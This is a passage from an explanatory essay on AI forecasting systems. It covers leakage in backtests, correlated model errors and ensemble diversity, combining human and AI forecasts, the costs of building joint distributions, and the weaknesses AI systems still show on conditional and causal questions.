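*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives an idea of how common leaks may be. It tested three models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and flagged 27% as likely leaks because all three models gave the correct outcome a probability of at least 95%. Without those questions, the Brier score of the best model, Claude Sonnet, worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. Some of the flagged questions were probably easy rather than leaked, so this change overstates the effect of leaks.

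FutureSearch points out that a model trained on more recent news can search more effectively, which gives it an advantage even if it doesn't know any of the answers. Developers who keep adjusting a system until it does well on one set of past questions may also fit it to the peculiarities of that set.

### Ten models are not ten independent minds

Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and their forecasting systems often find the same articles, so their forecasts can have similar errors. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

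This figure exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because subtracting the same outcome makes any two forecasters' errors look alike. Suppose two people make unrelated guesses that scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the events happen. The variance of each person's errors is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and 0.25 of that comes from the outcomes, which both people share, so the correlation is 0.25/0.26 = 0.96. Spiro's comparison with correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters is fair only if those were calculated the same way.

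The correlation of 0.77 limits how much averaging can improve the Brier score. By the formula in the previous section, averaging three equally accurate models with this correlation cuts the score by about 15%, averaging ten cuts it by 21%, and no number of models can cut it by more than 23%. Spiro's models were old and couldn't search, so the correlation may differ for current systems. But it may not be lower, since *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which stronger models had more highly correlated errors.

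A less accurate model can be the better addition to a pool if its errors are less correlated with those of the models already in it. Suppose a model's typical error is 10 points. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model reduces the typical error to 9.7 points if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them instead with those of a model whose typical error is 12 points reduces it to 8.5 points if the correlation is only 0.2.

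In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on 113 resolved Metaculus questions. They tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best mix used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on.

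Organisers can also create some variety among the agents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. It also reports that giving each agent different evidence prevented herding.

### Mixing human and AI forecasts

Human forecasters can add variety too. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the median human forecast and let them revise their own forecasts. The table gives the Brier scores.

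| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The plain average did significantly better than either model's own revision, so it is safer to collect human and AI forecasts separately and combine them with a formula.

Combining AI forecasts with people's works less well if the people have already consulted an AI system, as many top forecasters now do for research. Spiro looked for signs that the Metaculus crowd had moved towards language models' forecasts after ChatGPT came out. On 179 questions, the crowd's forecasts moved no closer to the models' than its growing accuracy would explain. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and Metaculus users may be less inclined than most people to copy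 a chatbot.

### Asking a thousand linked questions

At a few dollars per forecast, an organiser can ask an AI system for a whole joint distribution. The first event takes one question. The second takes two, one assuming that the first event happens and one assuming that it doesn't, and the third takes four. Multiplying the answers along each path gives the probability of every combination, and the probabilities automatically sum to 100%. Each added event doubles the number of combinations, and the number of questions is always one fewer:

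| Yes-or-no events | Combinations | Cost at $8 per question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | $56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $8,184 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $8.4 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | $8.6 billion |

Even with ten events, accuracy is a problem. The 1,024 combinations have an average probability of less than 0.1%, and each probability is the product of ten answers. If all ten answers are a tenth too high, such as 55% instead of 50%, the product is 2.6 times too high. The last questions also assume outcomes for nine other events, and a search may find nothing about that situation. An organiser can check the results by asking about the events in a different order, which should give the same joint distribution.

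Sampling makes larger sets of events affordable. The organiser asks about the first event, draws a random outcome using the system's probability, asks about the second event given that outcome, and continues through the last event. The result is one history, which is also a complete scenario. With 20 events, 200 histories take at most 4,000 questions, or $32,000. If two events have a 10% chance of both happening, the share of histories containing both will typically be within about two percentage points of 10%. However, a combination with a 0.1% chance has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in the 200 histories.

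Another way to ask fewer questions is to use a Bayesian network, which needs probabilities only for direct links. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds a network for each problem, asks a language model for the conditional probabilities and calculates the answer exactly. Companies already sell related services. The forecasting company Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

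### What AI systems still do badly

All these methods need good conditional forecasts. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems didn't seem to fully understand the conditional ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

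Consistency checks can miss this weakness. In the opening section's example, a burst of AI progress had an 8% chance overall but an 18% chance if an AI milestone happened. A system that ignores the condition and answers 8% both times is coherent, but a joint distribution built from such answers would treat every event as independent of the others, even if the organiser asked many more questions.

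Causal questions, about what a decision would change, are harder still. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the institute's Freeciv tests, in which a system reads a report on a game in progress and forecasts its future before the game continues. Even 100 replays may not be enough to measure a decision's effect. If a country's treasury grows in 62 of 100 replays with the decision and 50 of 100 without it, the apparent effect of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 7.

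*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the same test and argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. A model can do well by extending a trend, but it becomes overconfident if it doesn't allow for a war or conquest that might end it. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv benchmark, warns that a good score doesn't validate policy advice for human societies.

Nobody has properly tested AI systems on long-range questions, because good AI forecasting systems haven't existed for long enough. A Mantic forecaster quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks human judgment still has an edge on questions that span years. Ideally, researchers would remove all information about recent decades from a model and have it forecast those decades, but a model that is only instructed to ignore the information may still use it.

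AI systems, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Both gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2026. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to adopt the views of someone who expects fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system just gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. A person who held that view would raise some forecasts and lower others, such as the chance that companies will employ more human programmers in 2030. Asking the system to assume that superhuman AI arrives by 2030 makes the questions conditional, and AI systems handle those poorly. For now, an organiser who wants this view in the pool should ask people who hold it.
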